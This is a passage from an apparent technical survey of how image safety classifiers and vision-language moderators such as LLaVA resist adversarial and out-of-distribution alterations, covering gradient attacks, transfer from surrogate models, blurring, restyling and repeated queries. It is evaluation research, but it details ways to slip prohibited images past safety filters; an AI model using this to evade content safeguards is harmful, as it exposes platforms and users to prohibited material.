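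The vision-language models needed a different form of attack because they answer in words. The search looked for a change that would make the opposite verdict more likely, and a small language model then sorted each answer into safe, unsafe or uncertain. The table gives the resulting robust accuracy, first for web images and then for AI-generated ones:

| Classifier | Random noise | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool |
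|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 1.000 / 0.999 | 0.497 / 0.313 | 0.002 / 0.001 | 0.170 / 0.115 |
| MultiHeaded | 1.000 / 0.999 | 0.707 / 0.474 | 0.001 / 0.001 | 0.321 / 0.157 |
| Stable Diffusion filter | 1.000 / 0.999 | 0.603 / 0.353 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.047 / 0.069 |
| NSFW_Detector | 0.999 / 0.999 | 0.603 / 0.451 | 0.001 / 0.000 | 0.423 / 0.325 |
| NudeNet | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.105 / 0.076 | 0.000 / 0.003 | 0.092 / 0.082 |
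| LLaVA | 0.945 / 0.959 | 0.784 / 0.648 | 0.712 / 0.587 | 0.458 / 0.469 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.995 / 0.999 | 0.621 / 0.648 | 0.472 / 0.565 | 0.163 / 0.324 |

Random noise had almost no effect on the conventional classifiers, while PGD made them misclassify at least 99.7% of images with changes of the same maximum size. The linear example predicts this difference. But the random noise was too faint to see, so the near-perfect scores in the first column do not show how the classifiers would handle the coarse, visible noise that advertisers added to their pictures on Chinese social networks.

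Qu and colleagues summarise each model by averaging its four results. This is misleading as a measure of security because an attacker would not choose a method at random, let alone choose random noise. MultiHeaded and NSFW_Detector both average 0.507 on web images, which suggests that each would stop about half of all attacks, but both score only 0.001 against PGD.

The two vision-language models did better, with a robust accuracy of 0.47 to 0.71 against PGD, but these figures overstate their security. With the same budget, DeepFool lowered LLaVA's robust accuracy to 0.458 on web images and InstructBLIP's to 0.163, so PGD had missed many changes that would have caused errors. Part of the reason may be that PGD's loss measured how likely a particular answer was, whereas success depended on how the second model classified the answer. An attacker could also try every method on each image and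 use whichever worked. PGD or FGSM may have caused errors on some images where DeepFool failed, so LLaVA's robust accuracy on web images against all three methods combined could be anywhere from 0 to 0.458.

LLaVA's verdicts also seem somewhat unstable. Invisible random noise changed 5.5% of them on web images but barely affected the other models. PGD changed 28.8%, and up to a fifth of those changes might have happened with any noise.

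The test also mixes safe and unsafe images. Robust accuracy falls just as much when a safe picture is changed so that it gets flagged as when a prohibited picture gets through, but only the second is evasion. This hardly affects the PGD results for the conventional classifiers, because at most 0.3% of the images kept their correct label. Even if all of those were unsafe, and unsafe images made up only a tenth of the sample, at least 97% of the unsafe ones would have passed. The mix matters a great deal for the vision-language models. Unsafe images make up 36% of the web images in the dataset, and if LLaVA's sample had the same share, the 28.8% of verdicts that PGD changed could mean any evasion rate from 0 to 80%.

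Robust accuracy also leaves out images that a classifier got wrong before they were altered. A classifier that catches 70% of prohibited images and has a robust accuracy of 0.5 on those will catch only 35% of all prohibited images after alteration. Several models in the table miss many prohibited images without any attack, so their protection in practice would be worse than their robust accuracy suggests.

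There is only thin evidence that building on a large pretrained model makes a classifier more robust. Qu and colleagues conclude that it does because NudeNet, the only classifier trained from scratch, did worst. NudeNet was far behind the other conventional classifiers against FGSM, but PGD, a stronger attack, reduced the robustness of all five to nearly zero, so any advantage of pretraining disappeared. NudeNet also has a different architecture from the others, and with only one model trained from scratch, there is no way to tell which difference was responsible.

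They also found that every model except InstructBLIP was less robust on AI-generated images, and attributed this to the difference between those images and the photographs in most training sets. MultiHeaded doesn't fit this explanation well, because it was trained only on generated images, yet its robust accuracy against FGSM fell from 0.707 on web images to 0.474 on generated ones. Their results on confidence fit better. The conventional classifiers tended to be less confident about generated images, and the attacks succeeded more often where confidence was low. In the linear example, an image that starts closer to the threshold needs a smaller change to cross it.

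All seven models are now old, and PerspectiveVision, a version of LLaVA that Qu and colleagues fine-tuned themselves, resisted the same attacks much better. But newer classifiers can still fail. In 2026, computed changes got an explicit image past two commercial services.

### When the attacker does not have the model

Every attack in the table used the model's own gradients, which the operator of a commercial service keeps private. This is one reason to doubt that the results matter in practice. Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most real applications may not immediately need models that resist adversarial attacks. The known remedies are expensive and reduce accuracy, and other design choices may deal with the risk.

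Attackers can compute gradients when a service runs an open model, such as NudeNet or the Stable Diffusion filter, unchanged. Attacks on closed models do not always need access to the model's gradients. In *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2019) evaded the image detectors of five cloud providers using only the detectors' answers, though those products are long out of date.

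An attacker without the target model can also use transfer, which means computing the change on a model they do have, called a surrogate, and submitting the altered image to the target. The linear example shows why this can work. Suppose the surrogate's weights have the same sign as the target's for a fraction p of the inputs. Changing those inputs lowers the target's s and changing the rest raises it, so s falls by 1.5 × (2p − 1) overall. If the two models agree on only 55% of the signs, s falls by about 0.15, a tenth of the white-box figure but nearly 40 times what random noise achieves. To lower s by a full point, they would have to agree on 83%. A mediocre surrogate is therefore much better than none, but it may not lower s enough to get an image across the threshold.

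Attacks transfer well between deepfake detectors, which classify faces as real or synthetic. In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) attacked five detectors with changes they judged imperceptible, using an L∞ budget about three and a half times that of *UnsafeBench*. PGD succeeded on 99.6% of images when the attacker had the target model, and on 89.8% when the attacker computed the change on one of the other detectors. FGSM's success rate fell from 71.7% to 56.5% between the same two conditions.

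These rates may be higher than an attacker on an image safety classifier could expect. As Serrano and colleagues point out, deepfake detectors depend on faint traces in the image, which a small perturbation easily disrupts. Image safety classifiers look for more visible content, such as a naked body. The attacker's models had also trained on the same collection of faces as the defender's. When the researchers took the test images from a different collection, PGD's success rate fell to between 65% and 67%. The models on both sides still shared their training data, however, so this drop does not show how far an attacker's success rate would fall without the defender's data.

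Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, varied the training data as well. The title refers to three things an attacker may get wrong: the source of the dataset, the model architecture and the balance between classes. Each can match the target or differ from it, which gives eight cases, from a surrogate that matches in all three respects to one that matches in none. They collected images of cats and dogs, bicycles and motorbikes, and men and women, once from Bing and once from Google. They trained 72 classifiers on these images and ran about 13,000 tests with seven optimised attacks and six simple alterations.

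Architecture made the biggest difference. The optimised attacks worked best when the surrogate and target had the same architecture, and had almost no success when they did not. The researchers searched budgets of up to 0.3, thirty times the limit in *UnsafeBench*, and accepted a good deal of visible damage. A mismatch in training data mattered less. The best attack, which was designed for transfer, succeeded almost every time in four of the eight cases on pictures of men and women, and in two of those four the attacker had collected training images from a different search engine.

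Some of the other results suggest that image safety classifiers may be more vulnerable. The attacks transferred better on harder tasks. They mostly failed on bicycles and motorbikes, which the models told apart almost perfectly, and worked best on men and women, where the models' F1 scores ranged from 0.82 to 0.95. Many scores in *UnsafeBench* are below that range. It was also easier to disguise the rarer class in the training data as the common one than the reverse, so a classifier trained on relatively few prohibited images might be easier to evade. But the models only had to choose between two everyday subjects, and their architectures were already old in 2023.

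*DUMB and DUMBer* (Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by several of the same researchers, ran about 130,000 evaluations on the same three tasks. Most of the targets had been trained in ways meant to make them more robust, so low success rates are less surprising here. The attack designed for transfer was again the strongest. Two others, both close relatives of FGSM, succeeded on fewer than 5% of images in 24% of their evaluations. Success depends so much on the method and the surrogate that a single rate for "transfer attacks" would be of little use. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Akrm and Gomaa, 2025) compared 36 models and found that changes transfer better if the attacker computes them on a surrogate trained to resist attack. Tests with ordinary surrogates may therefore underestimate what a careful attacker could do.

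Changes transferred readily between deepfake detectors but often did not transfer between the classifiers in the DUMB studies, and it is unclear which group image safety classifiers resemble more. LLaVA uses the same CLIP encoder as most of the conventional classifiers in *UnsafeBench*. An attacker who guesses the encoder correctly has most of the target's architecture and many of its weights, which should help the changes transfer. None of these studies tested that case.

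An attacker who guesses wrongly about the target may do better with a simple alteration than with an optimised attack. Alecci and colleagues tested six simple alterations that need no surrogate, including blur, noise, greyscale, inverted colours and a black square over part of the picture. They compared each one with each optimised attack in all eight cases, making 336 comparisons per task. The simple alteration was more effective in 79 comparisons on bicycles and motorbikes, 81 on cats and dogs, and 101 on men and women. In most of these, the surrogate and target had different architectures. The black square was the most effective of the six and also did the most visible damage.

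## Changes unlike anything in the training data

Blurring a picture or covering part of it with a black square takes no knowledge of the classifier, yet in the transfer tests just described such changes sometimes worked better than optimised attacks. Researchers call them out-of-distribution perturbations. Each comes from a family of alterations with an adjustable severity:

x′ = T(x, s, r)

Here T is the alteration, x the original image, s the severity, and r any random numbers involved, such as the position of each speck in a noise pattern. Whoever makes the altered image x′ must choose T, s and r without using the classifier's gradients, scores or decisions. Images altered in this way must be rare in the training distribution, although there is no agreed cut-off for "rare". The correct label must stay the same, so a prohibited image must remain recognisably prohibited.

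The main families damage different parts of the picture:

| Family | What it does to the image | What usually survives |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Changes each pixel at random | Outlines and large shapes |
| Blur | Replaces each pixel with an average of those around it | Large shapes and colours |
| Compression and loss of resolution | Discards fine detail | Large shapes and most colours |
| Recolouring | Applies one rule to all the colour values, as in greyscale or inverted colours | Outlines and texture |
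| Geometric change | Moves pixels, as in rotation or stretching | Colours and local detail |
| Restyling | Redraws the picture, for example as a painting | The subject and the composition |

Restyling usually requires an image generator, which is itself a large model. Restyling still fits the definition if the generator gets no information from the classifier under test. But a generator redraws the whole image, so it can easily change the content by accident.

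There is no complete list of the ways an image can be altered. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 49 types of alteration, including text, watermarks and borders laid over the picture. Most such collections imitate accidents of photography and file handling. *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* (2023) instead collected alterations that attackers use or realistically could use.

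### What the definition leaves out

An unaltered image can also be unfamiliar to a model because its subject is new. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) call this novelty in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, and give the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a car whose vision model has no category for dogs. An image safety classifier with a fixed list of categories has the same problem. An altered image is different because the model could classify the original, so comparing the model's scores for the two versions isolates the effect of the alteration.

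Natural drift is a gradual change in what people upload, for example because they buy new phones or start posting AI-generated pictures. It doesn't come from altering particular images, so there are no originals for comparison. Making classifiers more robust to alterations may not make them more robust to drift. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that models that performed well on synthetic corruptions were not more robust to real shifts, though the models it tested are now old.

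An optimised perturbation may also be rare in the training distribution, since no camera produces such a pattern of pixel changes. Unlike blur, though, it is chosen for the error it causes. Replacing the classifier before making the altered images would leave the blurred copies the same but change the optimised ones, because the new model has different gradients.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, expressed the difference mathematically. If f(x) is the label that the classifier chooses and y is the correct one, then:

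corruption robustness = average, over alterations c, of P(f(c(x)) = y)

adversarial robustness = minimum, over ‖δ‖ < ε, of P(f(x + δ) = y)

The upper formula averages a classifier's performance over a list of alterations, weighted by how often each occurs in the world. The lower one gives its performance under the worst change within a perturbation budget. A classifier can do well on the first measure and badly on the second. The conventional classifiers in *UnsafeBench*, for example, did well on images with faint random noise but badly on images altered with PGD.

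### When noise stops being unfamiliar

Whether an alteration is out-of-distribution depends on the training set. Suppose a developer learns that noise defeats a classifier, adds noisy images to the training set and retrains the model. The same noisy test image is then out-of-distribution for the old model but not for the new one.

In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) measured how much difference such training can make. They designed six artificial distortions that should be rare even among billions of web images, and applied them to photographs of sixteen everyday categories, such as dogs and boats. They then trained a large model on about 336,000 other images with the same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on pictures broken into vertical lines, from 45.2% to 80.6% on pictures rebuilt as mosaics of other pictures, and from 24.6% to 67.4% on pictures partly covered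 by stickers.

The model still got a third of the stickered pictures wrong after training on thousands like them, so a familiar alteration can remain a serious problem. Ferreira and colleagues argue more generally that some out-of-distribution data are harmless, while some in-distribution data cause errors. They recommend judging a monitor by whether it catches wrong predictions, whatever their cause.

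Training on noise also does little to prepare a classifier for most other alterations. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* found that training on one type of corruption usually helped only with that type. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which training on one kind of blur did not even help with other kinds of blur.

Classifiers built on CLIP complicate the definition further because they have two training sets. CLIP itself was trained on 400 million captioned images, and the layer on top was trained on far fewer labelled ones. Black-and-white photographs and oil paintings are common on the web, but there may be very few among the labelled examples of prohibited content. An altered picture could therefore resemble images in CLIP's training set but none of those used to train the layer that makes the decision. Outsiders don't know either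 training set of a closed commercial service, so they can test whether an alteration causes errors but not whether it is out of distribution.

### ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

The standard test in this field is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich made by altering photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 object categories. It has fifteen types of corruption: three of noise, four of blur, three that imitate weather (snow, frost and fog), changes in brightness and contrast, local stretching, pixelation, and JPEG compression. Each comes at five severities, for a total of 75 versions. The test includes no restyled images, and stretching is its only geometric change.

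Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to measure how models handle corruptions they were not trained on, so they asked researchers not to train on these fifteen corruptions. They supplied four other types for use during development, including a change in colour saturation.

A raw error rate would be hard to compare across corruptions because some are much more damaging than others. The benchmark therefore divides a model's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. If E(s, c) is the percentage of images that a model gets wrong under corruption c at severity s, the corruption error is:

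CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] for the model ÷ [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] for AlexNet

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of CE(c) over the fifteen types, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. Here is an example for one corruption, with invented error rates:

| Model | Unaltered | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum of 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
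| AlexNet | 44% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 395 |
| Newer model | 24% | 36% | 50% | 66% | 80% | 88% | 320 |

The newer model's corruption error is 320 ÷ 395, or 81%, but this figure also reflects its lower error rate on unaltered images. To isolate the effect of the corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract each model's error rate on unaltered images from its error rate at each of the five severities. The total increase is 395 − 5 × 44 = 175 points for AlexNet and 320 − 5 × 24 = 200 points for the newer model. The relative corruption error is 200 ÷ 175, or 114%, so the newer model loses more accuracy to the corruption than AlexNet does.

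In the actual results, ResNet-50, a standard network at the time, had an mCE of 76.7 but a relative mCE of 105, so corruption raised its error about as much as it raised AlexNet's. Some later networks did better, including a large version of ResNeXt with a relative mCE of 80. ResNet-50's corruption error also varied widely by type of corruption, from 57 for brightness to 89 for a blur that imitates frosted glass.

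The benchmark's highest severity is poorly suited to studying evasion, because an attacker needs the altered picture to stay usable. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the severities as ranging from "negligible to pulverizing", and *SwordBench* (2026) left out severity 5 because it changes the images too drastically. Some of the errors counted in an mCE therefore come from pictures that would be useless to an attacker.

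### Results in 2025 and 2026

Models have improved much on ImageNet-C since 2019. *DINOv3* (2025) compared image encoders by keeping each one fixed and training a single layer on top, which is the simplest design for an image safety classifier. The DINOv3 model had the lowest ImageNet-C error score, 19.6, compared with 24.1 for its predecessor, DINOv2. SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP, which learned from images and captions as CLIP did, scored 30.0 and 33.0. Researchers summarise ImageNet-C results in more than one way, so these scores may not be on the same scale as ResNet-50's 76.7.

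Li and colleagues doubt that such gains mean the models can handle unfamiliar changes. Modern encoders learn from billions of web images, many already noisy, blurred or heavily compressed, and the researchers easily found images in LAION's collection that resemble the ImageNet-C corruptions. They also measured each benchmark's distance from LAION's images in CLIP's embedding space, which was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for their own distortions.

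They then tested 58 models on both benchmarks. Scores on ImageNet-C had levelled off, while scores on the new distortions were lower and varied widely. Low scores alone would be weak evidence that the distortions were unfamiliar, because models also score poorly when a distortion destroys the information in the picture. The training experiment described above largely rules this out, since a model could not have reached 80% or 90% if that information had been lost.

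Even on the new distortions, the best models matched or beat the best of 19 human volunteers, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds. The volunteers did better than every model on the strongest version of the vertical-line distortion, though. A few years earlier, people had done far better than models in such comparisons.

Saxena and colleagues tested eleven open vision-language models on multiple-choice questions about pictures, under 133 combinations of alteration and severity. Most mild alterations lowered a model's accuracy by a point or less. How bad a picture looked was a poor predictor of how many errors the models made. On one of the two sets of questions, a strong reduction in brightness lowered average accuracy by 1.6 points, while a mild glass blur lowered it by 8.1.

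The largest losses came from resampling and geometric distortion. The model Molmo2-8B lost 33.9 points to its worst alteration, about 70% of the 48.4 points it lost when it had to answer without any picture. Turning the picture upside down did more harm than 39 of the 42 strongest corruptions.

The questions covered everyday and academic subjects, so these figures are not error rates for content moderation. They do suggest that a moderation test limited to noise and compression would miss the alterations that cause the most errors in current models.

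### Painted and tiled pictures

Most of the evidence about image safety classifiers themselves comes from Qu and colleagues, who studied both natural drift and deliberate alteration. They compared web photographs with AI-generated images, which measures drift because the two sets contain different pictures. The generated images were noisier and more complex, and their embeddings formed a separate cluster.

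Besides the Stable Diffusion filter and NudeNet, discussed earlier, NSFW_Detector's F1 for sexual content fell from 0.78 on photographs to 0.68 on generated images. On violence, Q16's F1 fell from 0.69 to 0.61 and GPT-4V's from 0.77 to 0.71, though GPT-4V's score across all categories barely changed. LLaVA's F1 for sexual content rose from 0.67 to 0.87.

The effect also depended on the category. Q16's F1 fell from 0.76 to 0.38 on deceptive images but rose from 0.14 to 0.62 on images about health. Knowing that an image is AI-generated is therefore not enough to predict whether a classifier will do better or worse on it.

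To find out what caused the errors, Qu and colleagues grouped the misclassified images by similarity. Many of the generated ones showed nudity or violence in an artistic style, and many consisted of several small pictures in a grid. The researchers then tested both features directly by altering photographs that a classifier had already flagged correctly. These alterations are out-of-distribution perturbations in the strict sense, because every altered copy has an original.

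Researchers began with 40 sexual or violent photographs and made nine variants of each, six in an oil-painting style of increasing strength and three as grids of increasing size. After checking by hand whether the sexual or violent content had survived, they kept 17 originals and 153 variants, which must be all nine variants of each original kept. NSFW_Detector, NudeNet and Q16, all trained on real photographs, generally detected fewer of the variants as the style grew stronger or the grid larger.

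The selection of photographs exaggerates the effect a little. The classifier got every original right, so its accuracy started at 100% and could only fall. But that would not explain why accuracy kept falling as the alterations became stronger. The small sample is a bigger weakness, because each classifier's result is based on at most 17 photographs, so a single picture changes it by about six percentage points or more.

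The experiment also doesn't establish why grids are hard to classify. They may be rare in the training data, or the cause may be that each small picture gets only a fraction of the pixels that the classifier receives. It is also unclear whether a painted copy should keep the original image's label. Qu and colleagues judged images by their content regardless of style, but a platform that permits artistic nudity might want some of the painted copies to pass.

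### Optimised attacks from unfamiliar starting points

Most research treats unfamiliar images and optimised perturbations as separate problems, and tests defences against one or the other. Ferreira and colleagues, for example, define an adversarial input as a deliberate modification of in-distribution data. This separation can miss attacks that combine the two. In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) used PGD to alter images unrelated to a model's training data so that the model assigned them a label of the attacker's choice.

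One of their targets was a network that sorts the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 collection into ten categories of animals and vehicles. Its developers had trained it on optimised perturbations, one of the best defences at the time. The table gives the attack's success rate when every starting image had the same budget. In one condition the researchers picked the target label at random, and in the other they used the label to which the model assigned the lowest probability.

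| Starting image | Random target label | Least likely label |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (in-distribution) | 22.9% | 5.1% |
| ImageNet photographs | 44.9% | 4.9% |
| Photographs from the VOC12 collection | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Photographs from the internet | 46.3% | 12.2% |
| Random noise | 87.9% | 7.1% |
| Handwritten digits | 5.1% | 0.0% |

With a random target, the attack was almost four times as successful when it started from noise as when it started from a familiar image. Starting from unrelated photographs roughly doubled the success rate. A defence with a mathematical guarantee for familiar images also weakened, with the attack's success rate rising from 15.1% to 29.1%.

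Starting from unfamiliar images did not always help the attack. Handwritten digits made poor starting points, and noise helped little when the target was the least likely label. On an undefended network, unfamiliar images gave no advantage because the attack also succeeded every time from familiar ones.

Part of the advantage probably comes from random noise having no correct category. An attack on a photograph of a cat has to overcome strong evidence for "cat", whereas noise contains no real evidence for any category. Before the attack, the model's average confidence was 0.93 on familiar images and 0.52 on noise.

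Sehwag and colleagues also attacked ODIN, a detector meant to reject unfamiliar images. ODIN relies on models tending to be less confident about such images, and it caught at least 78% of them when they were unaltered. An optimised perturbation can raise the model's confidence, and after the attack ODIN missed between 69% and 82% of the unrelated photographs and digits, though it still caught all the noise images. Both defences had passed the usual test for their own problem, but neither test included unfamiliar images with optimised perturbations.

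This is only indirect evidence about evasion of an image safety classifier, because the attacker has to start from a prohibited picture and Sehwag and colleagues did not try altered copies of one. In their test on Clarifai, a commercial moderation service, they altered 30 harmless images so that the service flagged them as explicit, gory or drug-related, using about 3,000 queries on average. Such false alarms could overwhelm human reviewers.

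The closest evidence for evasion is Qu and colleagues' finding that optimised attacks usually worked better on AI-generated images than on photographs. This suggests that an attacker could do better by restyling a picture first, then computing a perturbation for the restyled version. Defenders would miss this risk if they tested restyling and optimised perturbations only separately.

There is also a mathematical reason to consider the two together. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that errors on noisy images and errors from optimised perturbations have the same underlying cause. The linear classifier from the previous section shows how this can be. Let d be the L2 distance from an image to the nearest image that the classifier gets wrong. If noise changes each number by a random amount with standard deviation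 σ, the chance of an error is:

P(error) = Φ(−d/σ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An error rate of 1% means d is about 2.3σ. The noise has a typical length of √150,528 × σ, or 388σ, because it changes every number in the image. The nearest error is therefore about 167 times closer than the noisy images are. Noise rarely reaches it because, as before, most of the random changes cancel out.

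Even if noise caused only one error in a million, d would be 4.75σ and the nearest error would still be about 82 times closer.

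## What tests with out-of-distribution changes reveal about an attacker

Anyone with a set of prohibited images can blur or recolour them and count how many of the copies a classifier passes. The test is cheap because it requires neither the model's gradients nor a search for the worst change. The case for applying its results to a deliberate attacker is an argument in four steps:

1. An attacker may use any alteration that leaves the content usable.
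2. Many out-of-distribution perturbations leave the content usable.
3. Each failure on one of them is therefore an evasion open to anyone.
4. A good score is therefore evidence that the classifier is secure.

The conclusion about failures follows from the definition of evasion. Suppose a classifier flags an image x but passes a blurred copy, x′, in which people can still recognise the content. The copy is an evasion because it belongs to C(x), the set of images that serve the attacker's purpose, and its score is below the threshold. The choice of blur didn't depend on the classifier, so someone who knows nothing about the classifier could produce the same file. The tester only has to confirm that the classifier flagged the original and that the content is still recognisable in the copy.

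The conclusion about good scores needs more support. One passing copy proves that a classifier is insecure, but a good score doesn't prove that it is secure, because a secure classifier would have to flag everything in C(x) and a test covers only a tiny part of that set. A good score is evidence of security only if insecure classifiers get good scores less often than secure ones, and only experiments can show whether they do.

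### Average risk and worst-case risk

Suppose a tester applies m alterations to each of N images that the classifier flags. Let eᵢⱼ be 1 if the copy of image i under alteration j passes, and 0 if the classifier flags it. The tester can then calculate two different risks from the same results:

average risk = (1/Nm) · Σᵢ Σⱼ eᵢⱼ

worst-case risk = (1/N) · Σᵢ maxⱼ eᵢⱼ

The average risk is the share of all copies that pass. The worst-case risk is the share of images with at least one passing copy, which is the attack success rate of someone who can try all m alterations on every image. Here is an invented example in which every copy remains usable:

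| Image | Noise | Blur | Greyscale | Rotation | Overlay | Does any copy pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | flagged | passes | flagged | flagged | flagged | yes |
| B | flagged | flagged | flagged | flagged | flagged | no |
| C | flagged | flagged | flagged | passes | flagged | yes |
| D | flagged | passes | flagged | flagged | passes | yes |
| E | flagged | flagged | flagged | flagged | flagged | no |
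| F | flagged | flagged | passes | flagged | flagged | yes |
| G | flagged | flagged | flagged | flagged | flagged | no |
| H | flagged | flagged | flagged | flagged | passes | yes |

Six of the 40 copies pass, so the average risk is 15%. But five of the eight images have at least one passing copy, so the worst-case risk is 62.5%. An attacker who gets one try per image and always uses blur would succeed 25% of the time. An advertiser who doesn't care which image gets through needs only one of the six passing copies.

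The average also depends on which alterations the tester puts on the list. If the tester added five more that the classifier handles perfectly, the average risk would halve to 7.5%, although every evasion in the table would still work. The worst-case risk can only stay the same or rise as the list grows.

If the average risk over a list of m changes is r, the worst-case risk is at least r and at most m × r (or 100%, if that is lower). It is lowest when the same images fail under every change, and highest when no image fails more than once. For a long list, this range is very wide. ImageNet-C has 75 versions of each image, so a classifier could get 98.7% of the versions right and still fail on one version of every image.

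Even the worst-case risk covers only the alterations on the list. An attacker can also combine two of them, vary their strength or invent a new one, so the risk over all of C(x) is at least as high.

### Repeated tries

Many alterations have a random part, so an attacker can apply the same one again and get a different file. If every try had the same independent chance p of passing, the chance that at least one of k tries passes would be:

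P(at least one passes) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 1%, this gives 63% after 100 tries and 99.3% after 500. But real tries are not independent, so these figures can be too high or too low.

Applying the average pass rate to every image overstates the risk when failures cluster on certain images. Suppose that half of the images pass on 2% of tries and the other half never pass. The average is still 1%, but after 500 tries the attacker has succeeded with only half of the images, not the 99.3% expected if every image had a 1% pass rate. Ford and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a classifier for small photographs with noise and tested it with noise. About 40% of the test images had an error rate of at least one in a thousand, and the other 60% had a lower one. Similar models got 9.6% of images wrong in slightly weaker noise and 22.5% in stronger noise, so the average error rate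 was presumably between those figures, with almost all the errors coming from the 40%.

The formula understates the risk when the attacker learns from each answer. *The Cost of Compression* (2025), a mathematical study of attacks on methods for summarising long lists of numbers, notes that many attacks on image classifiers add up small random changes that each push the output in the same direction. It suggests that the linear parts of neural networks may help explain why this works.

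Suppose an attacker tries 1,000 random changes of equal length on the linear classifier from earlier sections. The best one typically lowers the classifier's total, s, by about 3.2 times the standard deviation of a single change's effect. Combining the information from all 1,000 scores into one change of the same length lowers s by about 25 standard deviations. The advantage of combining scores grows with the square root of the number of tries, while the advantage of picking the best try grows extremely slowly. A test that applies random alterations and ignores the scores therefore represents a much weaker attacker than one who sees them.

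### What noise reveals about the nearest error

The best reason to treat a good score as evidence of resistance to an attacker is a formula from Ford and colleagues. It links a classifier's error rate in noise to the distance of the nearest error, assuming the boundary is flat. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 in each pixel value, an error rate of 1% puts the nearest error about 0.23 away, while the noise itself is typically about 39 long. A lower error rate means a greater distance, so a classifier that does better in noise also resists optimised perturbations better.

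However, the distance grows slowly. The last column of the table below gives the number of noisy copies of an image that a tester would have to try, without any errors, to be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than the figure in the first column.

| Error rate in noise | Distance to the nearest error | Error-free copies needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.31 | 3,000 |
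| 1 in a million | 0.48 | 3 million |
| 1 in 10¹⁵ | 0.79 | 3 × 10¹⁵ |

Testing 3 million copies instead of 3,000 extends the distance only from 0.31 to 0.48, while an invisible change of 0.01 to every number in an image has a length of 3.88. Stronger noise gives a greater distance for the same error rate, but Ford and colleagues calculated that even with a standard deviation of 0.6, the error rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ for the nearest error to be more than 5 away. A noise test can help rank classifiers, but no feasible number of copies would establish a distance that large.

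Ford and colleagues found that several networks behaved as if their decision boundaries were flat, although real networks' boundaries are not. For each test image, they compared the noise level that caused a 1% error rate with the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find. Most images lay close to the line expected for a flat boundary. Training on noise or on optimised perturbations increased both the noise level and the distance on average.

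They also tested several published defences that other researchers had already broken, including JPEG compression and random resizing of the image. None of these defences improved accuracy on noisy images. A noise test would have cast doubt on them before anyone designed an attack. That is a good reason to run noise tests, although here again the lesson comes from a bad score.

The formula fails when the boundary is curved. Suppose that a classifier makes an error only if a change pushes ten independent measurements past their limits at once. The errors then fill a region shaped like the corner of a box, instead of everything beyond a flat wall. If the tip of that corner is 0.23 from the image, the chance that noise lands in the region is:

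Φ(−0.23 / (0.1 × √10))¹⁰ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁷

That is about one in two million, compared with one in a hundred for a flat boundary at the same distance. A tester who assumed a flat boundary would estimate the distance as 0.49, more than twice the true distance of 0.23, which is the size of the change an attacker would need.

A boundary can also curve the other way. If errors surround an image at a distance of 38.8, about half of the noisy copies are errors, so the flat formula puts the nearest error at a distance of zero. A bad noise score would then make the errors seem much closer than they are.

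One of Ford and colleagues' examples shows how an average over noise can miss the nearest error. When they added noise to a photograph of a panda, the classifier labelled 0.1% of the copies "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246. A search for that label found one at 0.189, reasonably close to the prediction, but a search for any wrong label found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

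Robustness to small adversarial changes doesn't guarantee robustness to noise. Mądry and colleagues' classifier of handwritten digits resisted such changes well but got only 78.2% of noisy digits right, while an ordinary model got 96.9%. Ford and colleagues attribute this to the classifier not being close to linear.

Whatever the shape of the boundary, if a share μ of noisy copies are errors, at least half of all the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, which is 0.23 in the example above. For at least half of these copies, an attacker willing to post a noisy picture would need only a tiny further change to cause an error. But this result gives a maximum distance and no minimum, so it can show that a classifier with a bad noise score is vulnerable but not that one with a good score is safe.

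### Unfamiliar alterations with optimised settings

Noise is only one family of alterations. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, introduced a benchmark called ImageNet-UA to measure how models cope with unforeseen attacks of several kinds. It combines unfamiliar alterations with the search methods of optimised perturbations. Each attack alters an image x using a list of adjustable numbers, δ:

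x′ = A(x, δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

In the snow attack, for example, δ includes the brightness of the snowflakes. The attack uses gradients to find the settings that most mislead the classifier, so the result still looks like snow but causes far more errors than random snow. The budget ε limits these settings, not the total change in pixel values.

The original benchmark has six test attacks. Three add visible patterns (fog, snow and a striped texture called Gabor noise), one warps the image, one changes it within the JPEG format, and one changes pixels while limiting the sum of all the changes. Kang and colleagues trained 48 models on 100 of ImageNet's categories, varying the attack used in training and its strength. They tested the models against each attack at six strengths and scored each model's accuracy as a percentage of the best accuracy achieved by models trained on that attack. A score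 of 100 therefore means that a model does as well against an unforeseen attack as the best models trained to resist it.

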